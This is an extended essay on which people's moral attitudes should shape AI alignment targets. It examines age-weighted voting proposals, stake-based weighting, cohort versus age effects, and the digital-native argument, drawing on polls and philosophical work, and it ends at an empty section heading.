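# Whose moral attitudes should guide AI values, and how stable generational differences in morality are

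## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on the values people want them to follow. Developers need an alignment target, which is a set of values or judgements on which to train the system. A moral attitude here means a person's judgement, given in a survey or an experiment, that something is right, wrong, acceptable or required. People's moral attitudes differ, so any target will be closer to some people's attitudes than to others'. These attitudes vary with age, among other things, and some people hold that the young should have more say over the target than the old because they will live with the results for longer.

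YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a poll of 1,133 adult US citizens, found that 81% of people aged 65 and over opposed letting AI tools recommend how people should vote, compared with 64% of 18- to 29-year-olds. A developer that listened only to the oldest group would have clear support for making a chatbot decline to tell a user which candidate to vote for, and weaker support if it listened only to the youngest. Still, majorities of every age group object, and most of the gap comes from people who took no side. In the youngest group, 24% did not know or preferred not to say, compared with 10% of the oldest, while 13% of the youngest and 9% of the oldest would allow such advice. The groups differ more on realistic images of public figures, which 23% of the youngest and 12% of the oldest would let AI tools make. They hardly differ on definitive medical diagnoses.

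### How values get into an AI system

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that a developer first trains to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The moral judgements in that text shape what the model later produces, although nobody chose the writers for their moral views and many of them have died.

The next stage is preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more of what these raters prefer. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that in some versions another language model supplies the preferences. Li objects that the method treats preferences as values. Raters can be misinformed or can have limited their wishes to what their circumstances allow, and some of their preferences are passing tastes.

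Developers also write principles down. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its a Model Spec. Each describes in ordinary prose how the company's models should behave, and the company trains the models to follow it. A model's values therefore come partly from a vast number of writers, partly from a much smaller pool of raters, and partly from the few people who draft the principles. We have no reason to expect these groups to have the same mix of ages as each other or as the public.

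None of these techniques determines what the target should be. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and coping with a target that changes over time. Generational differences affect all three. If young and old people disagree, someone has to decide whose views to follow. If the disagreement is permanent, the population's average view will also drift as older people die.

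### Standing, measurement and combination

The question of whose values should guide AI has several parts. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates standing (whose moral views count), measurement (how designers find out what those views are) and aggregation (how designers combine them into one view that the system can act on). Baum was writing about systems meant to follow the pooled moral views of society, and his main point is that their designers cannot leave these choices to the machine. For example, a process that polls people about who should count already needs a list of people to poll. Similarly, American women first got the vote because men, who already had it, voted to extend it. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites Baum for much the same conclusion.

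Whether children have standing can make a large difference. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and elections routinely exclude them. Baum observes that denying them standing could change the views a chatbot expresses about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, whom younger people accepted more readily than older people did in the 2017 polling he cites. People not yet born raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

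People can also gain standing without anyone deciding to give it to them, as users do when a system learns from them. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 54% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they use chatbots to search for information, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over. A developer that trained only on its users' ratings would probably give young people extra weight by accident. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that work on alignment often leaves its target population underdefined, so the research literature offers little check on this.

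People's views are hard to measure because a person does not hold a single consistent set of them. Baum's example is time preference, the value that people put on future gains and losses relative to present ones. A review of 41 studies found discount rates from minus 6%, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from the researchers' choice of method. People not yet born cannot answer a questionnaire, so someone would have to answer for them as a proxy, and today's young are an obvious candidate.

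Combining moral attitudes has its own problems. In an invented example, three equally large age groups rank three policies for the chatbot in the voting case: declining to answer, comparing the candidates, and recommending one.

| Age group | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Compare | Recommend | Decline |
| Middle-aged | Recommend | Decline | Compare |
| Old | Decline | Compare | Recommend |

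Two groups out of three prefer declining to comparing, two prefer comparing to recommending, and two prefer recommending to declining, so the majority preference is circular. This is Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved more generally that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of modest-looking conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) nonetheless recommends social choice theory to developers, because they combine people's judgements in preference training whether or not they think of it as voting.

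Even where there is no circularity, the weight given to each person's views affects the result. One vote per person favours larger age groups, while one vote per age group gives each member of a small group more say. Weighting people by how often they speak up is worse. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, was soon repeating the obscenities of a persistent minority. Seth Baum returned to this weakness in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), pointing out that anyone able to manipulate society's aggregate values could bias the AI systems that follow them.

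All of this concerns combining the views of different people, which Kevin Baum and Slavkovik call social aggregation in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They distinguish it from moral aggregation, in which a system weighs several values against one another within a single decision.

### Four questions that sound alike

A pollster could ask people whether it is right for one person to tell another how to vote, whether they would do so themselves, whether they want other people to do so, or whether they want a machine to. YouGov asked about machines, so its figures don't show whether the young are more relaxed than the old about a neighbour who gives voting advice.

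People often answer these questions differently. Seth Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast, thinks she ought to drive slowly, and may wish that everyone else would. A driverless car that learned from her driving would drive fast, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would drive slowly to save energy. Either could be defended as following her true view. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found a similar split in their studies of driverless cars. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts these studies as a test for language models.

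It is less clear whether people hold machines to the standards they set for other people. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 US adults a version of the trolley problem. A runaway mine train will hit a wall and kill the four miners aboard unless it is diverted onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions of this scenario and said whether the diversion was permissible and whether it should happen.

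| Whose conduct participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman at the switch | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot at the switch | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a note that the company's engineers had programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the plain robot similarly; the 5.6-point difference in the right-hand column could be due to chance. The share who thought the engineers should program the robot to divert the train was 13.4 points lower than the share who thought the plain robot should divert it (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand such experiments). The evidence for a difference from the human repairman is weaker. On whether the train should be diverted, neither version that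 mentioned engineers differed from the repairman version by a conventionally significant margin.

So the experiment shows that what people want from a machine depends on whether they are thinking about the people who built it. It does not show that people set different standards for humans and machines. Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Some participants may have objected that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a policy for every future case. Others may have objected to giving such a decision to a machine at all. Earlier studies that they cite did find different standards in other dilemmas. More participants thought that a robot should use a victim as a means to save several people than thought that a human should. When resources were scarce, participants more often wanted an AI system than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit.

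Chen and Xie's result is limited evidence, because it comes from a stylised trolley problem and one American sample. But it is relevant to the research on generations, because most of the long-running surveys that track moral change ask people what they think is right or acceptable in human conduct. The result gives some reason to doubt that we can always infer from those answers what a chatbot should do.

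### Age, cohort and period

In demography, a birth cohort is the people born in the same span of years, such as everyone who started school in the same autumn. "Generation" is the everyday word for a broad birth cohort. Crooked Timber's *Pew quits the generation game* (2023) distinguishes the experiences that only members of a cohort share from what they have in common, at any given age, with everyone who has been that age before them.

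An age effect is a difference that comes from how old people are. Most people need reading glasses by about fifty, whatever year they were born. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them. Many people born before the early 1970s have a small round scar on the upper arm from smallpox vaccination, which most younger people lack and will not acquire by growing older. A period effect changes people of all ages at about the same time, as when both old and young people put on face masks in 2020. A single survey cannot separate an age effect from a cohort effect, because everyone who is 25 on the day of the survey was also born within the same twelve months.

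The familiar generation labels also pose a problem, because they divide a continuous range of birth years at points not set by the data. Pew Research Center defines Millennials as people born from 1981 to 1996, so someone born on the last day of 1996 shares a label with people fifteen years older but not with someone born the next day. *Open letter to the Pew Research Center on generation labels*, by the sociologist Philip Cohen, notes that Pew's five cohorts, from the Silent generation to Gen Z, span 18, 19, 16, 16 and 16 years, and that these arbitrary lengths are unrelated to the years between parents and their children. If attitudes shift gradually with birth year, dividing people into these cohorts makes the change look abrupt.

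Pew Research Center (2023) changed how it reports on generations in response to criticism of this kind. According to Fortune (2023), it now uses large amounts of historical data to compare generations and checks for period effects. It still sometimes uses the labels, but calls them ["general reference points instead of scientific facts"]. Readers can sensibly treat "Gen Z" the same way in any survey about AI.

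### Where the positions part

There are three competing positions on how age should affect the alignment target. The first gives young people extra weight because they will live with AI the longest and grew up with digital technology. The second gives every age group equal weight. The third ties AI to what people would value if they were better informed and had reflected longer, or to a target that later generations can revise, rather than to any generation's present attitudes.

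Which of these positions is most defensible depends on three factual questions and one moral one. The first is how far age groups differ. If they differ little, the choice between the positions will seldom change what a system does. The second is whether the differences last. If they are age effects, today's young will come to think as today's old do, and a target weighted towards the young would preserve views they will have abandoned. The third is whether anyone can forecast moral attitudes, at least roughly, as those who favour the young as stand-ins for the future must assume. The moral question is whether later views are better than earlier ones. Without some reason to think so, developers would learn from even a perfect forecast only what people will believe, and would still have to decide whether to build those views in now.

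## The argument that those who will live longest with AI should count for more

The legal scholar Urs Gasser argued in *AI Innovators Should Be Listening to Kids* (2019) that young people have a right to take part in the choices that will shape the technological world they and later generations will inherit. Gasser also thought they had a perspective that older people lack, because they are the first to grow up surrounded by AI. The argument from stakes does not need this second claim, about what young people understand, because it rests only on the fact that they will be around for longer.

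Gasser was asking for participation. To get from there to extra weight for young people's moral attitudes in the alignment target, we need something like this:

1. Decisions that developers make now about how AI systems behave will last for decades.
2. Today's young people will live under those decisions for longer than today's old people will.
3. People should have influence over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them.
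4. So young people should have more influence than old people over how AI systems behave.

Brexit shows why people find this argument persuasive. Bengtson and Albertsen (2023), in *The Voting Rights of Senior Citizens*, cite a poll taken after the 2016 referendum in which a third of British voters supported an upper age limit of 70 for votes on major permanent changes, on the grounds that people who won't live with the consequences shouldn't dictate them. They also cite a 2018 analysis by Peter Kellner, a former director of YouGov, who forecast that the majority for leaving the European Union would vanish by January 2019 even if nobody changed their mind, because enough older voters would have died and enough younger ones would have reached voting age. A decision can therefore outlast the narrow majority that made it. The same could happen if developers set an alignment target by today's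 average opinion and never updated it.

The first premise is a prediction about technology, the second is hard to dispute, and the third is a moral principle with its own history.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend a general form of the principle, that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, regardless of how strongly they feel about it. They think we already follow the principle in much of life. Towns settle local questions without asking the rest of the country, shareholders vote in proportion to their holdings, and individuals decide for themselves what to think.

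They give three reasons for weighting votes by stakes. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who hardly care outvote people with a lot to lose, which is a poor way of showing equal respect. People also have more control over their own lives if they have more say in whatever affects them most. The third reason is a small theorem. Let I(x) be how well option x serves a person's interests, and let f be a function that gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person gets a vote of weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, the size of the difference the choice makes to them. If everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests better, the option with the larger total of f(I) across the population wins, because the votes for an option add up to its supporters' gains and the votes against it add up to its opponents' losses. Each option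 has a single total, so majorities cannot form the cycles found in Condorcet's paradox.

The theorem supports age weighting less than it might seem to. Its weights have to be worked out separately for every pair of options, whereas age weighting would give young people the same extra weight on every question about AI. A 25-year-old, for example, may have more at stake than a 70-year-old in how an AI system screens job applicants, but less in how it answers questions about pensions.

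The theorem also assumes that people vote for their own interests, but moral attitudes are often about somebody else. If a 70-year-old thinks that a chatbot should never help a teenager hide an eating disorder, she isn't protecting her own interests, and how long she has left to live doesn't affect whether she is right. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that people may vote with the good of society in mind, and expect this mostly to help the better options win. But that doesn't justify giving such votes more weight when they come from people with longer to live.

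Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat proportionality as a guideline and do not insist on exact ratios. They would not give experts extra votes, because they think knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. They also think citizens' stakes in national elections are similar enough to justify equal votes, so they do not advocate weighting votes by age in ordinary politics. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also want votes to be proportional to how much a decision affects people, but they raise serious objections to how Brighouse and Fleurbaey set the weights.

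### Proposals to weight votes by age

Douglas Stewart, a visiting professor in California who was fed up with conservative retirees, proposed in 1970 that everyone should lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. He objected to old people imposing their values. In *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*, Van Parijs (1998) starts from Stewart's essay but worries instead that ageing electorates would vote for generous pensions and neglect the environment, leaving later generations worse off. The dispute over AI alignment is closer to Stewart's complaint because it is about values, but most of the later arguments for age weighting are about interests.

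Van Parijs considers seven ways of shifting electoral power towards the young. They include lowering the voting age, requiring some laws to win a separate majority among younger voters, and giving people more votes the longer they can expect to live. In a simple version of the last scheme, an American would have three votes at 18, two from about 27 and one from about 55.

Van Parijs then finds a serious problem with the scheme. In the 1994 figures he uses, white American men could expect to live another 50 years until age 24, but black American men only until age 16. Black men would therefore never qualify for the third vote. Van Parijs calls this unacceptable and says the number of votes would have to fall with age at the same rate for everyone. That is surely the right fix, but it weakens the argument from stakes. To avoid adding to an existing injustice, the scheme would ignore real differences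 in how long people will live with a decision.

Van Parijs concludes that disfranchising the elderly is "definitely a bad idea". One of his reasons is that a new majority of the young could treat old people worse than justice allows. He has more confidence in giving younger people the vote and in making governments listen to an official guardian of future generations.

*Age-Weighted Voting?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presented a scheme by the philosopher William MacAskill. Votes cast by people aged 18 to 27 would count six times as much as those cast by people aged 68 or over, with the multiplier falling by one for each decade in between. MacAskill quotes an estimate that this would lower the effective median age of US voters from 55 to 40. He said the idea needed much more investigation before he would endorse it, and he wasn't sure that young people take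 a longer view.

Such ideas still have few supporters. Arandjelović notes in *A Modest Proposal for Preventing the Votes of People with Short Life* that critics have almost universally dismissed an upper age limit for voting. Extra votes have had a little more support. The University of Bath's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy* discusses Samuel Moyn's suggestion that Americans explore combining weighted and proxy votes, with extra votes going either to the young or to parents on behalf of their children.

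MacAskill also mentions a case that I think goes to the heart of the matter for AI: someone voting on their deathbed.

Only moral concerns can guide the vote of someone who has nothing to gain or lose. Courts similarly bar judges from cases in which they have a stake. A larger stake is a reason to give someone's views more weight if developers want people's interests represented, but it may be a reason to give them less if developers want good moral judgement.

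### What the weighting changes

Suppose a developer asks adults whether a chatbot should compare election candidates for its users. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Age group | Share of adults | Approve | Average years left | Share of the total weight if years left count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 30% | 65% | 55 | 49% |
| Middle-aged | 35% | 45% | 35 | 36% |
| Old | 35% | 35% | 15 | 15% |

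With equal weights, approval is 0.30 × 65 + 0.35 × 45 + 0.35 × 35 = 47.5%, so the proposal fails. Weighting people by years left means multiplying each group's share of adults by its years left, which gives weights of 16.5, 12.25 and 5.25, or 34 in total. Approval is then (16.5 × 65 + 12.25 × 45 + 5.25 × 35) ÷ 34, or about 53%, so the proposal passes. Van Parijs's three, two and one votes would give about 52%. MacAskill's multipliers would give about 53% if the groups were people aged 18 to 37, 38 to 57, and 58 and over, with equal numbers in each ten-year band.

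The weighting adds 5.7 percentage points to approval at any level of support, provided that the gaps between the age groups stay the same. If support were ten points higher in every group, the weighting would raise approval from 57.5% to about 63%, and the proposal would pass either way. If support were ten points lower, the proposal would fail either way. The weighting changes the outcome only when approval under equal weights is between about 44% and 50%. If the gaps between the groups were half as wide, the weighting would add only 2.8 points, and that range would also be half as wide.

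A majority of every age group in YouGov's poll objected to AI tools that recommend how to vote, so no weighting by age could have produced a majority in favour. Weighting would matter more often if a developer used the percentages themselves, for instance to decide how strongly a chatbot should present one answer as the accepted view. Even then, the effect would be small wherever the age groups answered similarly.

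### How long a decision about AI lasts

Counting all 55 of a young person's remaining years makes sense only if the decision lasts that long. If the developer in the invented example reconsiders after ten years, all three groups have equal stakes, because everyone lives through the whole decade (assuming each person lives for their group's average remaining years). Approval then goes back to 47.5%. If the decision lasts 20 years, approval is 48.7%. It reaches 50% only if the decision lasts about 29 years.

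Developers often release new models and rewrite their guiding documents. A decision could still outlast the model it was made for if later models learned from the output of earlier ones, or if institutions came to depend on it. Bengtson and Albertsen point to research on path dependence, which suggests that laws often stay in place once passed. Value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes very hard to change for a long time, would be an extreme case of such persistence. Without persistence of some kind, the case for giving extra weight to the views of those who will live longest with AI is much weaker for a chatbot's current settings than for choices that would be hard to undo.

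There is even an argument for giving old people more weight when a decision can be reversed. Bengtson and Albertsen quote it from Poama and Volacu's *Too old to vote?* (2021). A 25-year-old who loses an election will have many more chances to undo the result than an 80-year-old. Where a decision affects both equally, the 80-year-old might deserve a heavier vote as compensation. Bengtson and Albertsen reply that this overlooks the earlier elections in which the older person could vote. That reply is good for elections but doesn't carry over well to AI, because older people had no chance to influence chatbots' values when they were young.

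### People not yet born

Weighting people by their stakes also means counting people who have not been born. Suppose the decision in the example lasted 100 years and the number of adults stayed constant. Today's adults would live about a third of the total adult years under it, and today's young adults alone would live about a sixth of the total. People who are now children or do not yet exist would live the other two-thirds. Strict stake weighting would therefore give most of the influence to these people, and today's young adults could claim that share only as their proxies.

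Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that someone should represent the interests of people who cannot represent themselves, and would choose whoever is most likely to do it well. But they give this role to the electorate as a whole. They argue that designing institutions on the assumption that old people without children do not care about the future would be insulting and might make the assumption true.

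There is little evidence that young people would be better at guiding AI values. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* reviews studies of how patience varies with age. Five found that older people were less patient, six found that they were more patient, and three found no relationship with age. Many of these studies asked about delays of less than a year, so they are weak evidence of how people weigh outcomes decades away.

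Studies of policy choices are more relevant. John cites an analysis of 305 Swiss referendums by Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues, which found that a 20-year-old was 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. But Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked 1,213 Americans about accepting tax increases and benefit cuts now to avoid larger ones later, and found no discernible effect of age.

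Concern about long-term damage may not decline steadily with age. In a 1990 Swiss referendum on giving up nuclear power, support was 64% among voters under 30, 32% among those in their fifties, and 46% among those over 60. Van Parijs, who discusses the vote, suggests that the oldest voters may judge long-term damage more impartially because they have less to gain from current ways of living.

None of this research is about AI, but it undermines the assumption that a longer life ahead makes people better guardians of the distant future. John concludes that simply giving the young more power would do little to make governments less short-sighted. He instead proposes citizens' assemblies of young people, with a scheme to hold members accountable later for how well they served future generations.

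### What old people have at stake

A person's stake in a decision depends on how strongly it affects them as well as for how long. An old woman who relies on an AI system to remind her about medicines, call for help if she falls and keep her company may be exposed to its values for most of the day, while a student who uses a chatbot to tidy essays may barely notice them. In the invented example, if each year under the policy mattered about 2.4 times as much to an old person as to anyone else, weighting by stake would no longer produce a majority in favour.

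Bengtson and Albertsen accept that old people may have more at stake in areas such as health policy, while younger people have more at stake in education. They also consider that people's interests may outlive them, as a grandmother's interest in her grandchildren's lives might. They still think that, if the point of voting is to let people protect their interests, it is justified to give most people over 70 a vote that counts for less in most decisions, because most decisions will affect old people for less time. Taking away old people's vote altogether would not be justified on this view, because they would then have no way to protect their interests.

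### Whether unequal weight is disrespectful

Bengtson and Albertsen argue that giving old people less say doesn't imply that they matter less. They use an example from Bengtson's earlier work, in which someone gives their only candy bar to a diabetic with low blood sugar instead of to a healthy child. The reason is need, so the choice doesn't imply that the child matters less. Age also differs from race in that the young can expect to grow old, so they have no good reason to look down on people whose votes count for less.

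John adds that old people often have more money and social influence, so extra votes for the young could make power more equal overall. He also repeats MacAskill's point that under a permanent scheme everyone's vote would count for more when they were young and less when they were old, so people who live a full life would all have the same total voting power.

That last reply does not apply to people who are already old when the scheme begins. A 75-year-old today had no extra voting weight at 20 and would now have less than younger people. MacAskill suggested phasing the weights in so that nobody ended up with less power than they would otherwise have had. But a slow transition would be of little use if developers made the most lasting choices about AI in the next few years, and the argument from stakes is strongest for those choices.

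Bengtson and Albertsen also consider the view that democracy is valuable because it lets people relate to one another as equals. They argue that, on this view, the right weights depend on how people in a particular society treat each other, and that in some societies old people's votes should count for more.

### Consulting young people and adopting their attitudes

Young people who campaign on AI often ask for less than extra weight for their views. Social Tech Trust's *Don't Build AI Without Us* (2026) includes a manifesto by the Youth Voice Forum of the EY Foundation, a British charity. The forum's members want to help define the problem a product should solve, test the product, identify harms and decide what good outcomes look like. They insist that their feedback be able to change the final design, and they want founders to be able to say what changed because young people were involved.

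This would give them real influence, but they do not ask for more than older people have, or for AI systems to copy young people's moral attitudes. Many of their demands would suit a 75-year-old equally well, including privacy, clear explanations, a way to challenge important decisions, and the option of dealing with a human.

Lawes (2026), in *The Future Report*, similarly reports that young people want to help decide which values should guide AI, and do not claim to have all the answers. Dan Lawes runs the youth organisation My Life My Say and was writing as a guest on Google's blog. Neither appeal is a representative survey, and both came out of projects with corporate backing, so we can't infer from them what young people in general want. They do show that people can ask for a say without asking for more say than others.

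A developer could meet these requests without changing whose moral attitudes it aims to reflect. It could recruit teenagers to test a chatbot, learn from them that its advice on bullying makes matters worse at school, and rewrite the advice. The teenagers would have influenced the design through their knowledge of the harm. But if the developer trained the chatbot to judge assisted dying as the average 20-year-old does, 80-year-old users would get that judgement too. Young people's longer life expectancy does not justify this, because the developer would need a reason to think the judgement a good one for all its users.

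## The argument from growing up with technology

Growing up with digital technology might give young people better judgement, even though having longer to live does not. Gasser hinted at the argument that people who spent their childhoods online know from experience how this affects privacy, friendship and attention, so their moral attitudes about technology are better informed than those of people who first used it as adults. Supporters of this argument often call people who grew up online digital natives.

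In the World Economic Forum's *AI ethics for children*, members of the Forum's AI Youth Council, which is for people aged 14 to 21, make this argument from their own childhoods. Grace Knickrehm, born in 2003, gave in to peer pressure and joined Instagram at 11. She came to feel that unseen people were always watching and judging her, and she grew afraid of making mistakes. Guido Putignano says he wasted many days watching videos. Ecem Yilmazhaliloglu opened her first social media profile at eight to play games with school friends, and says that many people her age fell victim to hackers, stalkers or strangers with false identities. Jianyu Gao says the adults around her could not teach her to protect herself because they were as ignorant as she was. If she is right, only people who were children at the time learned what it was like to grow up with this technology.

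High school student Fischer and academics Harrison and Figueroa (2026) reason similarly about chatbots in *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives*. A New York measure requires companion services to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The paper reports that many teenagers find these notices easy to ignore and would rather have the system nudge them towards other people. The World Economic Forum argues on similar grounds that young people are more than stakeholders, because their experiences provide "useful intelligence".

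However, most of the Youth Council's memories are of social media. Angelica Sirotin, another member, calls people born from 2013 to 2024 the first true AI natives. The oldest of them are now about 13. So for chatbots, the argument favours children over people in their twenties, who first encountered chatbots as teenagers or adults.

Growing up with technology justifies giving young people's moral attitudes extra weight only if it has changed those attitudes, if the change is greatest on questions about technology, and if the new attitudes are more reliable than the old ones. Without the second condition, the argument would also give young people more say over how a chatbot discusses assisted dying, even though using Instagram as a child gives them no particular insight into that subject.

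### What Dutch children want from robots

Supporters of the argument also cite a survey of Dutch children, which the University of Twente and the charity KidsRights ran between July and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out (La Fors, 2023, *2022 AI-register van kinderen in Nederland*). The 374 participants were aged 4 to 16, and most were between 6 and 13. Some took part through their schools and others while visiting the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. One set of questions was about whether they would like a robot to help them in various jobs.

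| Robot's job | Would like it | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 55.3% | 41.0% |
| Police officer | 41.5% | 54.8% |
| Babysitter | 37% | 59% |
| Family doctor | 35.3% | 61.3% |

La Fors suggests that children refused robots in jobs where the children would feel most dependent and exposed. Some of their reasons were plainly moral. A seven-year-old girl objected to robot shop assistants because the human ones could lose their jobs. An eight-year-old girl pointed out that a robot friend would learn only from her, and asked how she would then know how to make others happy.

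The World Economic Forum's *Children’s ethical standards can help us build human-centric AI* concludes that children can contribute standards that adults often don't consider. The percentages can't show this without adults' answers to the same questions, and adults might well rank the four jobs in the same order. The questions also asked what children would like, which is not quite the same as what they think is right. KidsRights' *Dialogue with children about ethical and social standards for artificial intelligence* calls the study representative, but explains that any child could take part and that nobody asked about economic background. It also reports that 70.6% of the children didn't know the term AI before taking part.

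Even if children do notice what adults miss, this survey suggests a different explanation from the one the digital native argument needs. La Fors credits children with human-centred skills that adults have often unlearned. That would be an effect of age rather than technology. Today's children would lose the skills as they grew up, and the next children would have them. We might still have good reason to listen to children, but not to keep giving the same people's views extra weight when they are 40.

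### How technology changes moral attitudes

Philosophers have a theory of how inventions alter morality, called techno-moral change. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes an influential version by Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues. In this version, people mostly follow moral routines without noticing them. A new technology can disturb a routine and make people argue about it, and sometimes they end up with a new one. Nickel and colleagues object that routines can also change without argument, and that the prospect of an invention can cause an uproar before anyone has used it. They think the theory must also explain who becomes uncertain, and about what.

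*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology can change morality. It can give people new options, make some choices easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people in a relationship expect of one another, shift power between them, and change how people perceive a situation.

Their main example of technology changing the consequences of an act is contraception. They cite an estimate that it cut the risk of unwanted pregnancy from upwards of 85% a year to less than 5%. That risk had been one reason for the taboo on sex outside marriage, and the taboo weakened once the risk fell. People could change their minds about sex while caring just as much about avoiding unwanted pregnancy. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) adds that moral concepts, such as "reproductive autonomy", help determine what effect a technology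 has.

The pill affected older people as well as the young, and its effects varied among the young. Nickel and colleagues found uncertainty among American students and their parents, and among doctors, who argued over whether prescribing it counted as medical treatment. Many Catholics softened their opposition while church authorities remained opposed. Many Black women wanted to control their own fertility but distrusted birth control programmes because of a history of coercion.

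### Whether technology changed this generation

Digital technology has probably changed moral attitudes too. Danaher and Sætra observe that people who left the house used to be unreachable by telephone and needed no excuse. Anyone with a mobile phone may now have to explain why they didn't answer. But people of 60 carry phones as well, so this could easily be a period effect. According to UNRIC's *The AI Generation*, 97% of people aged 16 to 29 in the European Union used the internet daily in 2024, compared with 88% of the whole population. If daily use is what changes attitudes, most older people have been exposed to it too. The digital native argument therefore depends on the same technology having a deeper or more lasting effect in childhood.

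The historical cases can't settle that. So much else changed in the 1960s that nobody can isolate the pill's effect from the history alone, and Danaher and Sætra themselves say that ideologies, institutions and material conditions also matter. Comparing today's 20-year-olds with today's 60-year-olds is no better, because the two groups differ in age and current habits as well as upbringing. Comparing people of the same age whose home towns got fast internet in different years would be more informative, provided the towns were otherwise similar.

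Childhoods also differ widely within a generation. Joy Fakude, the Youth Council's South African contributor, had a toy laptop and later a BlackBerry, but little access to Wi-Fi. She says that technology had no great impact on her life, and that many South African teenagers don't know what AI is. A developer who gave extra weight to everyone under 25 because of their digital upbringing would be giving it to many people who had no such upbringing.

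### Attitudes to AI by age

The evidence is mixed on whether the young are the keenest on AI, as they should be if growing up with technology made people favour it. The Governance Institute of Australia's *The generation that will shape AI is also the most worried* reports on a 2025 survey in which Gen Z had turned against companies' use of AI more sharply than any other generation and was also the most anxious about AI. Gen Z's net rating of corporate use had been +8 in an earlier survey. By contrast, a speaker in the Internet Governance Forum's *Elevating childrens voices in AI design* (2025) described an American survey from late 2024 and early 2025 in which children tended to be more optimistic about AI's effects on creativity, schoolwork, media literacy, online safety and cyberbullying.

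The two surveys differ in country, age range and question, so they don't contradict each other. A teenager can be glad of help with an essay and still object to an employer who uses AI to sift job applications. But the Australian result weakens the argument that upbringing explains young people's attitudes. Gen Z's childhood did not change during the swing, so something more recent must have caused most of it.

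Familiarity with technology does not necessarily bring approval of it or much knowledge of the debate about it. *Understanding Generation Z Ethical Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence* (Jeffrey, 2022) reports a survey of 147 students at an American college in March 2019. About half had little or no awareness of public discussion about the ethics of AI, although 63% felt at least moderately strongly that there should be such discussion. Students who worried more about ethical problems also tended to want more discussion of them, but this is only a correlation. The survey used a convenience sample, included no other age group, and predates today's chatbots.

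Upbringing might also affect moral concern for AI systems themselves. Danaher and Sætra point out that robots and AI could become new partners in relationships, which raises the question of what people owe them. Someone who has chatted with machines since nursery school may find that question less strange than their grandparents do. The Dutch children mostly doubted that a robot could be a friend, because it lacks human qualities such as humour and empathy, though a 12-year-old boy thought it possible if robots acquired humour and human feelings. La Fors did not ask whether it would be wrong to mistreat a robot, and people can think they owe something to a creature they would not call a friend.

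To find out whether technology has changed attitudes most on questions about technology, researchers would need to track the same people's answers to those questions and to other moral questions over time. They would also need to word the questions carefully, because two age groups could both call privacy important and mean different things by it. Nickel and colleagues note that when Google introduced its camera-equipped glasses, people began to use several ideas of privacy alongside the usual one of control over information.

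### What experience can teach

Using a technology teaches people things that a description doesn't convey, such as how hard it can be to stop scrolling. But people can draw opposite moral conclusions from similar experiences. Putignano, who regrets the days he lost to videos, looks forward to an AI system that tracks thousands of parameters of his life and predicts his future self. Knickrehm, who felt watched on Instagram, would presumably be less enthusiastic. Both grew up with the technology, so a developer can't decide how much a chatbot should remember about its users just by deferring to digital natives.

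Judging whether a technology has made life better also takes some knowledge of life without it. John Stuart Mill thought that people who have experienced two pleasures are best able to compare them. By that standard, a 45-year-old who made friends before social media and has used it since can better judge how it changed friendship than a 15-year-old can. But the 15-year-old knows more about being a child with a smartphone. Neither can make the full comparison, because each grew up either with smartphones or without them.

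The World Economic Forum's *Why world leaders need to heed youth voices at Davos* (2026) calls today's young people the most AI-literate generation in history, but the consultancy EY warns that Gen Z is "not always a good judge" of what it knows about AI. People can also be skilled at using a system without understanding what it does to them, just as many people drive well without knowing what exhaust fumes do to their lungs.

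### The circularity objection

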